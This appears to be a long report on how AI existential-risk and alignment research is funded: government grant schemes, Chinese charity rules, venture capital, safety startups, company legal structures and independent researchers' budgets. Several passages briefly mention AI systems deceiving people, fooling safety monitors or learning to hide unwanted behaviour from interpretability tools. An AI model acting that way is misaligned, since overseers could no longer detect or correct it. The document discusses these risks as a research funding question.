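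The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed each application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. They then helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60.

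About one application in 13 therefore succeeded. Boudreau and colleagues put the usual success rate at the NSF at about one in four. The Alignment Project rejected roughly seven in eight applications at the first stage, then funded about six in ten of those it had shortlisted. The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* scheduled the first results only a week after the 10 September deadline. Unless many applications came in early, staff who kept to that timetable had to make the first cut very quickly.

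The winners were announced publicly on 20 February 2026, just over five months after the deadline. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, they came from eight countries, out of 42 with applicants. Without the number of applications from each country, it is impossible to tell whether the reviewers favoured some countries or received more applications from them.

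Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. The average was about £450,000 if the 60 projects shared all of the £27 million the fund had reached by then. Grantees could also get computing power, advice from the institute's alignment researchers, and investment from private funders if their work had commercial uses. The debate applicant's $80,000 request would have been near the bottom of the range. The advice might have helped her almost as much as the money, since Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, was the institute's chief scientist when the fund opened.

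The institute welcomed people new to the subject, and the three projects it publicised come from different fields. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, both economists, are studying how to design rules and incentives for AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method that may make it easier to predict what kind of model will result. All five were well known before they applied. The institute picked impressive examples for its announcement, so they are weak evidence of how unknown applicants fared.

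OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (£5.6 million), about a fifth of the £27 million fund. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that manages research funds for donors, administers the contribution. OpenAI told Business Today that its money would not influence which projects won. This is easy to believe for the first round, because OpenAI announced the gift the day before the institute announced the winners. The institute names 16 backers, including Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, but its awards announcement gives an amount only for OpenAI, so taxpayers' share of the fund is unclear.

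The money may also have been a one-off. In February the government said that a second round would follow, and in March the AI Security Institute still expected applications to reopen in the summer, according to its *Our priority research areas*. By August the institute said on the project's website that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. The £27 million is about 2% of what private funders look set to commit in 2026, so losing a second round would matter less for the field's total funding than for applicants who had no other way into the field.

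The AI Security Institute also has smaller schemes. Its *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund that offers £50,000 to £200,000 to universities and nonprofits in any country, and an earlier scheme that chose 20 projects on protecting society's essential systems. People without an institution cannot apply to the Challenge Fund. It normally pays monthly in arrears, after grantees report on their milestones. A university can easily cover a salary for a few weeks, but a new nonprofit without savings may not be able to.

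Britain also pays for research by employing researchers. The institute says it has recruited over 100 technical staff, about twice as many as the forum post on the field's growth listed for September 2025. Someone who studies existential risk and is willing to work on the government's questions may find it easier to get a job there than a public grant.

Another British agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), supports the Alignment Project and has its own £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI. ARIA planned to develop a mathematical model of an AI system's setting, a precise statement of what must not happen there, and software that lets the system take only actions proven safe. ARIA put more money into this one approach than the Alignment Project spread over 60 projects, so researchers who doubted the approach had little to gain from the programme.

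The European Union mostly funds work on trustworthy AI through its general research programmes. In 2025 its AI Office also offered contracts worth about €9 million for help assessing dangers from advanced models, including loss of control. These contracts pay for advice to a regulator, and give researchers less freedom to choose their questions than a grant would.

### How China's rules shape the work

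In October 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, argued that independent AI safety research in China has "basically no money". It attributed this more to charity rules than to a lack of concern. Chinese charities must register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision. Since a 2023 amendment, Article 4 of the Charity Law has also put charity work under the leadership of the Communist Party. Foreign nonprofits must register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, and the public-security authorities oversee this system.

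Shawn Shieh, a researcher cited by ChinaTalk, found that many Chinese nonprofits used to get 80–90% of their funding from abroad, but got a similar share from domestic sources in the years after China passed its law on foreign organisations. If so, an American donor can't simply send money to a promising group in Beijing, even if the government likes the group's work.

ChinaTalk also points out that Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Still, about 10% of the Chinese money, or roughly $2.1 billion, went to scientific research. That is more than private funders worldwide look set to commit to AI safety in 2026, and a small share of it could support a whole field of independent research. So the obstacle must be where donors choose, or feel able, to give. Companies provide 77% of Chinese donations, and they have good reasons to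 stay with causes the government already approves of, such as health and education.

The claim that independent groups have almost no funding is plausible, but nobody has published a total to check it against. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) makes the same point, and notes that research groups are concentrated in universities. It also reports that Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that follows Chinese AI safety, counted 57 papers on the safety of advanced models for April 2026, up from around 36 for June 2025. Chinese research is growing, apparently without much independent money, though the count doesn't show how many of the papers concern extinction.

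The Chinese state pays for much of the work. The government-backed Shanghai AI Lab produces about a tenth of the papers in Concordia's database, but it also develops models. According to ChinaTalk, so does the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, where safety research competes for money with the academy's other work. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reported that leading Chinese institutions launched a counterpart to the British institute in February 2025. ChinaTalk describes it as a network of people already employed at those institutions, with no budget or staff of its own.

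State support can favour problems that officials already recognise. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Richard Chen, July 2026) reported that the authorities had begun to build a safety test for AI models in response to concerns such as data leaks and false answers. These are real problems, but a company can fix them without asking whether a much more capable model might escape human control.

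Private companies in China have a more limited way to fund this research. Companies must get an AI product onto a government list before launching it to the Chinese public, and ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* counts more than 6,000 approved companies. Some vendors now handle the paperwork, and some firms sell broader safety services. The filing rules mostly cover the content of a model's answers, including politically forbidden material, so customers will pay for tests of that content. A firm might use the income to study loss of control, but no customer needs that research for a filing.

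Some influential people in China want more resources to go into AI safety. Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* quotes Zhang Hongjiang, a partner at a Chinese venture capital firm, calling for more testing of the reliability and security of models. His view fits ChinaTalk's argument that a lack of money and career opportunities is a bigger obstacle than indifference. Chinese researchers have almost nowhere else to seek funding if their university isn't interested, while an American researcher turned down by the NSF can still apply to Coefficient Giving.

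### Describing extinction as a security problem

An applicant for public money usually has to describe her work in the funder's terms. The debate applicant could adapt her proposal to three of the calls above without changing much of the experiment:

| Call | What the funder wanted | How she could describe her experiment |
|---|---|---|
| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | A precise standard of safety, with rigorous tests | A measurement of how often lay judges accept a wrong medical answer |
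| AI Security Institute, Challenge Fund | Solutions to security problems | A defence against chatbots that criminals have altered to give harmful medical advice |
| AI Security Institute, Alignment Project | Ways to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions, even if they try to | A test of whether people can catch a system that is trying to mislead them |

None of these descriptions is dishonest, and reviewers who think extinction is far-fetched can support the work for other reasons. They can also assess it more easily, because a study can measure whether lay judges accept fewer wrong answers. That also gives an official something to defend if a politician asks what the public got for its money.

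However, describing the research this way can start to change it. When the UK government (2025) announced the Challenge Fund, it asked for "clear, tangible security solutions". To satisfy reviewers who took this literally, the applicant might spend half her budget on imitating criminals' methods and drop the hardest debates, in which the misleading system has more knowledge than anyone judging it. Those debates matter most for existential risk but are also the most likely to produce a disappointing result.

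Some research is hard to recast. Forecasting when AI might become dangerous doesn't make any product more secure, and neither does a mathematical theory of what makes something an agent. A study of whether governments should slow AI development may conflict with the policy of the government that would pay for it. Even if public money becomes a large part of the field's income, such projects will probably still depend on private donors.

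Vague terms also help researchers outside the field. A laboratory that has worked on robustness for ten years can apply to the same call with better preliminary results and no plan to change its research direction. Open Philanthropy was worried about this problem after the 2015 competition. A reviewer who doesn't know which applicants care about existential risk has no reason to prefer them, and may be right to choose the stronger laboratory if the call is only about robustness.

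Respectable terms can also become unwelcome. In 2023 an American researcher could cautiously describe work on existential risk as "safety", but in 2025 the US government removed that word from the name of its own institute. The British institute had made a similar change, but five months later it launched the Alignment Project, and Irving used the launch to warn that misaligned systems might act in ways beyond human control. If the debate applicant had applied during the six weeks in 2025 when the fund was open, she could have told Irving's colleagues exactly why she wanted to run her experiment.

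## Will venture capitalists and angel investors pay for it?

Investors will pay for research relevant to AI existential risk if it leads to something customers want to buy. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, has raised $207 million from investors, more than Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant. A group that proves theorems about AI systems, or advises governments on how to regulate them, can offer investors very little. A lot of research falls between these cases and could attract investment if the researchers changed it. People in the field disagree about whether they should.

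### How a venture fund earns its return

Venture funds raise money from pension funds, universities and rich families. Their managers usually have about ten years to buy shares in young companies, sell them and return the proceeds. The shares rarely pay anything until an "exit", when another company buys the startup or it lists on a stock market.

Suppose a fund of $100 million puts $5 million into each of 20 companies, ignoring fees, and gets 20% of each. A company that does well will raise money again, perhaps three times, and each time give new investors a fifth of its shares. The original fund's stake shrinks to 20% × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 10%. If somebody then buys the company for $1 billion, the fund receives about $100 million, just enough to pay its investors back once. In general:

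Exit value needed = amount the fund wants to return ÷ share of the company it still owns

Investors who lock up their money for ten years want more than their money back. If they hope to triple it, which works out at a little under 12% a year, the fund has to return $300 million, and its companies have to sell for a total of $3 billion. If 12 of the 20 fail completely and seven sell for $100 million each, the fund gets $70 million from those seven, so the last company has to sell for $2.3 billion.

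Gad Weiss explains in the 2026 law article *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that investors count on a few very successful companies to make up for most of the others, which fail. A fund manager therefore looks for startups that could become enormous. She may turn down one that will probably sell for $100 million, even though she would double her money, because 20 such companies would return only $200 million to the fund.

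An alignment theory group has almost no chance of passing this test. For example, five mathematicians who study how an AI system could reason reliably about copies of itself, and who publish everything they prove, would have no customers. However good their theorems were, the fund's tenth of the company would be worth nothing unless someone wanted to buy the company. The most likely buyer would be an AI company that wanted to hire them. If it paid $50 million, the fund would get its $5 million back and make no profit. Until the sale, the mathematicians would have a reason to keep their best results secret, and afterward they would probably lose the freedom to choose their own questions.

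Weiss describes a common version of this deal, in which a large company hires a startup's employees and licenses its technology, and the licence fees repay the investors. Amazon has reportedly made such a deal with Adept AI, Google with Character.AI, and Microsoft with Inflection.

A company that tests AI models has a better chance, but it may have to change what it tests. Suppose five developers each pay it $5 million a year to look for dangerous behaviour in the most advanced models. If buyers of the company would pay ten times its revenue of $25 million, it is worth $250 million, a quarter of what the fund needs to get its money back. To be worth $1 billion, it would need revenue of $100 million, for example from 500 ordinary businesses paying $200,000 each. Those businesses would mostly want to know whether a chatbot gives wrong answers or leaks customers' data. The multiple might be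 higher or lower than ten, but so few developers build the most advanced models that a company testing only those will find it hard to grow large enough.

### Why nobody can sell a lower risk of extinction

Economists call something a public good if one person can enjoy it without leaving less for others and nobody can exclude people who don't pay. Street lighting is an example, and a lower risk of extinction is an extreme one. Suppose the debate applicant's research cut the chance of extinction by one in a million, and each of the world's eight billion people thought this was worth a dollar. The research would be worth $8 billion, but she could not raise even her $80,000 by selling it, because people who didn't pay would be just as safe as those who did.

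AI companies have more reason to pay than anyone else. If a company worth $500 billion had a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would destroy the company, a method that halved this chance would be worth up to $2.5 billion to its shareholders.

However, the method would be worth the same $2.5 billion to them as an investment whether the disaster it prevented would have ruined only the company or killed everyone. Fear of lawsuits doesn't make preventing extinction worth more to them, because nobody would be left to sue. The method also can't protect the company against a disaster caused by a rival. If using it delays a product by six months, a less careful rival may take the company's customers.

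Safety work therefore finds buyers mostly when it also prevents some smaller harm to the buyer. The following table is a rough guide.

| Work | Likely buyers | What they want | What they have little reason to fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | AI developers and businesses that use their models | Fewer failures and proof that they follow the rules | Tests for dangers that no customer has met |
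| Security | Developers, governments, banks | Protection against theft and attacks | Protection for people outside the contract |
| Monitoring | Businesses whose AI agents write code or handle money | Fewer expensive mistakes | Research on agents clever enough to fool the monitor |
| Interpretability | Developers, medical and biological researchers | More reliable models and new discoveries | Slow basic research on how to detect deception |
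| Study of deceptive models | A few leading developers | Early warning about their own models | Most of it |
| Governance | Governments, occasionally | Advice on questions they already have | Most of it |
| Alignment theory | Almost nobody | Perhaps the researchers themselves, as employees | Nearly all of it |

Geoff Ralston runs a fund that invests in safety companies, but in *How profits can drive AI safety* he accepts much of this. He thinks purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to work for existential threats from misaligned systems, and that these threats call for public investment, international cooperation and sustained research. His admission is worth taking seriously because he would gain from claiming that markets could handle these threats too.

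### What investors have paid for so far

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in London in late 2021 to do alignment research on a larger scale. *We are Conjecture, a new alignment research startup* lists backers who had made their money elsewhere in technology, including Sam Bankman-Fried and Stripe's founders, Patrick and John Collison. According to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, a harsh assessment by two anonymous authors, Conjecture received about $10 million in 2022 and grew to at least 22 employees. If each employee cost $200,000 a year, including computing, the money would have lasted a little over two years.

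Early in 2023 Conjecture released Verbalize, a program that turns speech into text. The anonymous critics estimated that about a third of the staff were working on products. They thought Verbalize was no more powerful than existing free software, though they had not seen a careful comparison. The product had little to do with alignment research, although its profits could have paid for that research.

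Conjecture had also replaced its original research agenda, which included a lot of interpretability, with one that it kept partly secret, and many of its interpretability researchers left. The critics worried that the company had no clear plan for balancing profit and safety. They did not show that investors had caused the change of agenda, and grant-funded groups change direction too.

Goodfire's product is much closer to its research. Lightspeed Venture Partners led the company's first funding round, of $7 million, in 2024. Menlo Ventures led a $50 million round in April 2025 that included Anthropic, according to SV Daily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the time that this kind of interpretability was among the best bets for making AI systems understandable and steerable. B Capital led the next round, which raised $150 million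 at a $1.25 billion valuation, according to Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*.

Goodfire sells a platform that lets customers examine a model's internal activity, change its behaviour and monitor it in use. The company says it halved the rate at which a language model made things up by using interpretability in training, and that it found a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease by studying a model trained on biological data. It works with the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft. A hospital or software company can see the value of this work without having any view on whether AI could cause extinction.

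The same tools could help detect a deceptive AI system, so investors are paying for some research that matters to existential risk. They also expect Goodfire to grow. For anyone who bought shares at the latest valuation to make ten times their money, the company would have to be worth at least $12.5 billion. Goodfire is putting more effort into training models and into biology, which probably have more customers than detecting deception does. Some alignment researchers also worry about using interpretability in training, because a model might learn to hide unwanted behaviour from the tools meant to find it.

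In 2024 Goodfire said it aimed to "mitigate catastrophic risks". On its website, it now describes its mission as building "the next generation of safe and powerful AI". The new wording would suit almost any AI developer, but it is weak evidence that Goodfire's priorities have changed, because companies often rewrite such statements and Goodfire still describes alignment as essential.

Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised $1 billion within a few months without a product. Weiss quotes its claim that "safety, security, and progress are all insulated from short-term commercial pressures". Investors can wait for revenue if they think they may eventually own part of the most valuable technology ever built. The five mathematicians can't offer investors that prospect, because their theorems would not produce a superintelligent machine.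 A company can attract this kind of money for safety research only if it also plans to build the dangerous technology itself.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, started on donations. In its *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024), it still told donors it had room for more funding. On 20 January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. It said demand for its research and tests was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit.

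The investment firm 50Y led Apollo's first funding round, and more investors wanted to join than Apollo had room for. Apollo did not say how much it raised. The money is for a new product team, which began with tools to monitor and control AI coding agents. Apollo plans to sell to frontier AI companies first and adapt the tools for a broader market later, which is roughly what one would expect given the economics of a testing company.

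Apollo did not expect customers to pay for everything, and philanthropy still covers part of its governance work and some of its research. The company bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuation firm. Apollo suggested that the nonprofit's remaining money could support evaluation as a field, the science of scheming (AI systems secretly pursuing goals of their own), and governance of the risk of losing control of AI.

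So far the change does not seem to have displaced this work. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes a governance team that studies loss of control and the use of powerful models inside the companies that build them. In November Apollo published an account of a pilot in which six of its evaluators spent four months with OpenAI, following how the company trained, tested and internally used its models. But ten months is a short time, and the pressure to sell will probably grow if Apollo needs a second round of funding.

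An evaluator that depends on AI developers for business also has a conflict of interest, whatever its legal form. If its findings embarrass a customer, the customer can hire a more lenient evaluator. Publishing the results helps, and Apollo promised public reports on the OpenAI pilot.

Some organisations become companies for more practical reasons. Luthien, a nonprofit interested in the safety of coding agents, joined an accelerator (a short programme for startups) that accepts only for-profit organisations. It also complained that grantmakers moved too slowly, and it was still waiting for the US tax authority to decide whether donations to it were tax-deductible.

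### Angel investors and safety-minded funds

Angel investors buy shares in young companies with their own money. They don't owe anyone a return, so they can back a company that will probably never be worth a billion dollars, or accept a loss because they think the work makes extinction less likely. Most invest enough to start a company but not to keep a laboratory going.

Anthropic's first investors were an exception. Jaan Tallinn led its $124 million round in May 2021, when the median startup round at that stage was $11 million, according to Weiss, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested. Bankman-Fried led the next round, of $580 million, in April 2022. Weiss points out that well-known advocates of work on existential risk led these rounds, rather than the investors who usually back young startups. No conventional venture firm led a round until Spark Capital did in May 2023.

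Tallinn and Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic was very profitable, and part of the profit may now go to AI safety. It is much harder to say whether the investment made the world safer. The founders had left OpenAI over worries about its direction, and money from people who shared those worries may have let them spend longer on safety research before they had to sell anything. But Anthropic became one of the leading developers, and competition from its models pushed rivals to release better ones. Google and Salesforce invested in 2023, so Anthropic might have found ordinary investors anyway, perhaps later and on worse terms. If it would have been funded regardless, Tallinn and Moskovitz are responsible for little of the benefit or the harm.

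Safety-minded investors can also lose their shares. After FTX failed, its bankruptcy managers sold its stake in Anthropic. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had also backed Conjecture, so the failure removed an investor from two well-known companies in the field.

Several funds now deliberately invest in safety companies. *AI Safety & Entrepreneurship*, a wiki page last edited in September 2025, lists many of them, mostly using the funds' own descriptions.

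| Investor | What it is | What it backs |
|---|---|---|
| Juniper Ventures | A venture fund | Goodfire, Apollo Research |
| Safe AI Fund (SAIF) | Ralston's early-stage venture fund | Apollo Research, Lucid Computing, the AI Underwriting Company, Chimera Cybersecurity |
| Macroscopic Ventures | A Swiss nonprofit that makes grants as well as investments | Apollo Research |
| Halcyon Futures | A nonprofit with its own venture fund | New projects, through both grants and investments |
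| Metaplanet | Tallinn's investment firm | Advanced technology, with grants for projects that don't suit investors |

Three of the five invested in Apollo's first round, so a founder rejected by one of them may have few independent alternatives. Some of the companies they back matter more for existential risk than others. Lucid Computing makes technology that proves where an AI model is running, which governments might need to verify compliance with any agreement to limit AI development. Chimera protects small businesses against cyberattacks, which is useful but has little to do with extinction.

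Even with good intentions, Juniper needs a huge success as much as any other venture fund if its own investors want to triple their money. Macroscopic, a nonprofit investor, has more freedom. It can put $1 million into a monitoring company and, if the stake triples, give $3 million to theorists who will never have anything to sell. It can also give the theorists $1 million now, which could be worth more than $3 million later if transformative AI is only a few years away.

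### Should more safety researchers start companies?

Ralston, a former president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, argues that safety makes progress possible because people use only what they trust. Airlines carried an estimated five billion passengers in a year because decades of work had made flying feel routine, and the cybersecurity industry, which he values at about $300 billion, lets companies do business online. He thinks AI safety has to become profitable because philanthropy and regulation will not be enough on their own.

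Aviation is an odd example to use against relying on regulation, since governments helped make flying safe by investigating crashes and making the resulting rules compulsory. That also took many crashes, and nobody would survive an extinction to learn from it. Similar rules for AI could bring safety companies more customers, because developers would have to buy independent tests if governments required them before the release of powerful models. Supporters of safety startups add that a government can more easily require a tool that companies can already buy.

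Supporters also think that customers give better feedback than grantmakers. A research group can survive for years by persuading a few funders that its work matters, while a company that makes a useless tool runs out of money. This is an advantage in a field where feedback is slow. But customers can only tell the company whether the tool helps them now, and a monitor that sells well for three years could still miss the first agent capable of deceiving it.

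The financial argument for venture funding is stronger. Venture capitalists have far more to invest than AI safety donors have to give, and there are many of them, so a founder rejected by one can try another. Startups can offer their staff shares, which helps them compete with the big AI companies for engineers. If investors funded monitoring and security tools, grantmakers could spend more on theory and governance.

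The most common worry is that researchers will change their work to suit investors. The debate applicant could start a company whose software uses a second model to argue against a medical chatbot's answers before patients see them. Hospitals might well buy this if it reduced errors. But her experiment needs a model trained to defend wrong answers as persuasively as possible, which no hospital wants. She would probably spend her first two years making the product faster and cheaper, and would still need a grant for the experiment.

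One founder spent about 18 months building a system to automate safety research. The company raised $125,000 and had to spend more than half of it on computing and contractors. At an accelerator, the founders interested in AI safety learned that investors mostly wanted security tools. This founder stuck to the original plan, though the project was too far from a product for most investors. Meanwhile, AI companies released products that did more and more of the same things. Coefficient Giving, the main grantmaker, later turned down a request for about $1 million, citing a lack of research experience.

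Researchers who live on grants also adjust their work, to produce publishable papers and to suit the preferences of a few funders. Investment and grants influence research differently enough that the field could benefit from having both, as long as neither displaces the other.

A more serious objection is that safety startups could speed up AI development. If Goodfire makes models more reliable, more businesses will buy them, and developers will have more money to build the next ones. Supporters reply that so many people already work on making AI more capable that a few small companies can hardly make a difference. This is convincing for a ten-person monitoring company, but it would have been wrong about Anthropic, which was once a small company. A venture fund gets most of its return from one company in 20, and the harm from safety startups could be just as concentrated. An investor who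 worries about this should care less about the average startup than about what the most successful one would become.

### Can a company's legal form protect its mission?

Founders have tried to keep their companies from drifting by limiting profits, giving power to outsiders and choosing unusual legal forms. Weiss examines all three measures and concludes that they are fragile.

In 2019 OpenAI tried to limit profits by setting up a company, controlled by the original nonprofit, whose first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Later investors reportedly had lower caps.

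In late 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control, and news reports said that investors wanted the caps removed. AI Safety Newsletter's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring* summarises the protest that followed. Critics argued that the plan would dismantle safeguards OpenAI had once championed. OpenAI partly gave way and completed a revised plan in October 2025. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* explains that the company is now a public benefit corporation, still controlled by the nonprofit, which has been renamed the OpenAI Foundation. Shareholders now own ordinary stock that grows in value with the company, which suggests that the caps have gone, though Weiss avoids saying so outright. If they have, they lasted about six years and were dropped once OpenAI needed more money than investors would provide on the old terms.

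Most startups could not have capped their investors' returns. If a $100 million fund invests $5 million with returns capped at ten times the investment, it can get back at most $50 million. Even if the company becomes the most valuable in the world, that investment can't pay back the whole fund.

Weiss also argues that a cap can turn an investor against safety. In Weiss's example, Romeo and Juliette each own half of a company worth $100 million. Its managers want to add a safety feature that is equally likely to raise the company's value to $120 million, perhaps by preventing lawsuits, or lower it to $90 million because of the cost. On average the company gains $5 million. Juliette has no cap, so her stake rises from $50 million to an average of $52.5 million, and she votes for the feature. Romeo can't receive more than $50 million. He gets $50 million if the feature pays off and $45 million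 if it doesn't, an average of $47.5 million, so he votes against it.

The result depends on the size of the cap. With a cap of $500 million Romeo would agree with Juliette, and with a cap of $5 million he would not care. It also depends on the feature being profitable on average. Suppose instead that the company would be worth $200 million if it released a dangerous model and $120 million if it didn't. Juliette would lose $40 million if the company held the model back, while Romeo, with his $50 million cap, would lose nothing. Weiss accepts that caps help when profit and the public interest conflict like this, and these are the decisions that matter most for existential risk.

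However, investors can often profit in ways that a cap does not cover. A large technology company may back an AI startup to get early access to its models or to sell it computing power. Weiss cites a survey of 79 corporate investment units in which only 11% put financial returns ahead of such strategic goals. A cap on OpenAI's payouts did not limit what Microsoft could earn by putting OpenAI's models into its own products.

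Anthropic relied on outsiders instead. In 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company and gradually gain the right to elect most of its board. Weiss doubts that this formal power is enough. Trustees who know that the company will fail without its investors' money or a partner's computers may feel they have to give in. They also understand the technology less well than the founders do, so they could block something harmless or let something dangerous through. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent.

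Becoming a public benefit corporation is easier, and Anthropic, Goodfire and Apollo have all done it. This legal form protects directors who spend money on safety, but Weiss points out that they hardly need the protection. Directors of an ordinary company can defend such spending as good for its long-term value, and courts rarely overrule them. The law also does little to make the directors of a public benefit corporation put safety first. Elon Musk's xAI started as a similar kind of company in Nevada, so a donor or an employee can't infer much from the label about how careful a company will be.

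Weiss worries that unusual structures will deter investors, and cites a count of 707 investments in public benefit corporations between 2013 and 2019, compared with about 50,000 venture investments overall. But the count may be low only because few founders chose the form. Goodfire raised $207 million as a public benefit corporation, and Apollo had more willing investors than it needed. Both had safety-minded funds among their backers, and neither told investors it would cap their profits. This fits Weiss's view that weak protections deter few investors because they impose few constraints.

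His argument is mostly theoretical, since only OpenAI and Anthropic had tried the stronger structures. In an earlier summary for the European Corporate Governance Institute, he said that two companies were too few to generalise from. He also suggested that such structures might be better at advertising a commitment to safety than at enforcing one.

Apollo has gone a little further than the label by reserving board seats for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI. Mission directors get one of the three seats now and two of six if the board grows, so the other directors can outvote them. Weiss points out that even an ordinary company can give chosen people a veto over particular decisions by contract. A veto over selling Apollo to an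 AI developer, or over withholding a finding that would embarrass a customer, would protect its mission much better than a third of the votes. Apollo says it is still working on further safeguards.

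## What does living on short grants do to a research career?

An independent researcher can live on grants, but these usually last a year or less, and tax, insurance and research expenses use up much of the money. She also has to apply for the next grant before she has results from the current one. A job at an AI company would solve most of these problems, but the company would decide what she may publish and, to some extent, whom she may talk to.

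### From application to renewal

The debate applicant's $80,000 request is normal for an individual. The Long-Term Future Fund, where many people in the field got their first grant, gave between about $5,000 and $200,000. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, a call that closed on 31 October 2026, offered $30,000 to $100,000. Foresight expects reviews to take about three months and gives rejected applicants no individual feedback. It can also provide computing and a desk, but it rarely considers applications for money alone. It strongly prefers people who will work in person at its offices in San Francisco or Berlin.

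Suppose a researcher wins a twelve-month grant, and funders take three months to decide on an application and another month to pay. To avoid a gap in her income, she has to submit her next application by the end of month eight, or by the end of month five if she wants time for one rejection and a second attempt.

Her experiment doesn't fit this schedule. She might need four months to train the debaters, four more to run debates in front of lay judges, and two for the physicians to mark the verdicts. At month five she can show a funder two trained models and some debates that no physician has marked. If she waits to apply until she has results at month ten, she will go two months without income even if the first funder accepts her, and five if only the second does.

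A funder that reads her application at month five will therefore judge her on much the same things as the first time, mainly her plan and what other people say about her. She could improve her chances by running an experiment that produces something publishable within a few months, and that would give her another reason to drop the hardest debates.

She also has no supervisor. If she picks medical questions that are too easy, a colleague might notice in the first week, but alone she might not find out until the physicians mark the verdicts. A supervisor could also have written her a reference. Independent researchers can find mentors or rent desks near other researchers, but they have to arrange this themselves and often pay for it.

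### One year's budget

The following budget assumes she lives in the United States, has no other income, and pays tax as a self-employed person. The prices are illustrative.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lay judges | 100 people for 3 hours each, at $20 an hour | $6,000 |
| Physicians | 60 hours at $150 an hour | $9,000 |
| Computing | Training and running the debaters | $10,000 |
| Desk, software and one conference | | $5,000 |
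| Health insurance | $500 a month | $6,000 |
| Tax | Federal and state | $10,500 |
| Left to live on | | $33,500 |

After research costs she has $50,000. About $7,100 of this goes to Social Security and Medicare, because self-employed people pay the employer's share as well as their own. She ends up with about $2,800 a month, roughly what an employee would take home from a $40,000 job with health insurance provided. She has no paid holiday or sick leave, and saves nothing for retirement. If the next grant arrives three months late, she has to stretch the money over 15 months, which leaves her about $2,230 a month.

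She could ask for more. If she got an extra $20,000 for herself, she would keep about $14,000 after tax. But people who have never been self-employed may not know to budget for tax and insurance, and some may worry that a larger request will look greedy. The tax can be uncertain because it depends on the country and the terms of the grant, so she may also need an accountant.

### The Long-Term Future Fund

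The Long-Term Future Fund started in 2017 as part of EA Funds, a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. People could apply at any time, without an introduction, for money to learn new skills, change careers or do independent research. By 2026 it had made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. That is an average of about $42,000, though the median AI safety grant was about $25,000.

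The fund relied on part-time grantmakers who worked mostly in research, policy or field-building. They accepted about 19% of proposals in one 2021 round and 54% in another. Even the lower rate was more than twice the Alignment Project's success rate of about one in 13. But these rates come from only two rounds, so they are weak evidence of an applicant's chances in later years.

The fund depended on outside money. In 2022, about half came from direct donations and about 40% from Open Philanthropy. In 2023, after the FTX collapse had removed another source of small grants, the fund's managers appealed publicly for money, and Open Philanthropy offered to give two dollars for every dollar from other donors, up to a limit. The fund still gave away $6.67 million that year, perhaps two-thirds of it for AI safety, and planned to give $8.4 million in 2024.

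The fund's giving to AI safety had probably fallen to about $3 million by 2025, though it had not published a payout report for a long time. By the summer of 2026 its managers were preparing for a transition, and applicants faced possible delays. On the budget above, the debate applicant would have to cover about $2,800 from savings or debt for each month of delay.

The LTFF's transition turned out to be a closure, and *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives several reasons for it. Other funders had set up programmes for the same kinds of applicants, and the managers had other work they thought would do more good. The manager who announced the closure also doubted that more hours of evaluation were the field's greatest need. In this manager's view, full-time grantmakers have too little contact with real research to develop deep opinions of their own, so they find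 it hard to back ideas other people overlook.

The last reason matters most to independent researchers, because an organisation with a finance department is easier to pay than a person working from home, whatever the quality of the research. Grants to individuals, to companies and to work close to politics were often legally complicated or risky for the reputation of the Centre for Effective Altruism. They also took a disproportionate amount of time, so the manager had begun to rule some of them out.

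The fund was short of money in 2023, but it closed with about $3.7 million unspent. Its managers decided to direct about $2.8 million to existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and to give about $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Lightcone waived its usual fees to avoid suspicion of a conflict of interest. A commenter replied that the bigger conflict remained, because in such a small field much of the money would go to the evaluators' friends and former colleagues.

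Applicants who had agreed to share their proposals did not need to apply again, because the managers sent their applications to Lightcone Commons. The managers also promised an answer to everyone still waiting. Applicants who had refused to share their proposals had fewer chances of funding, though the old fund could still pay them from its remaining money.

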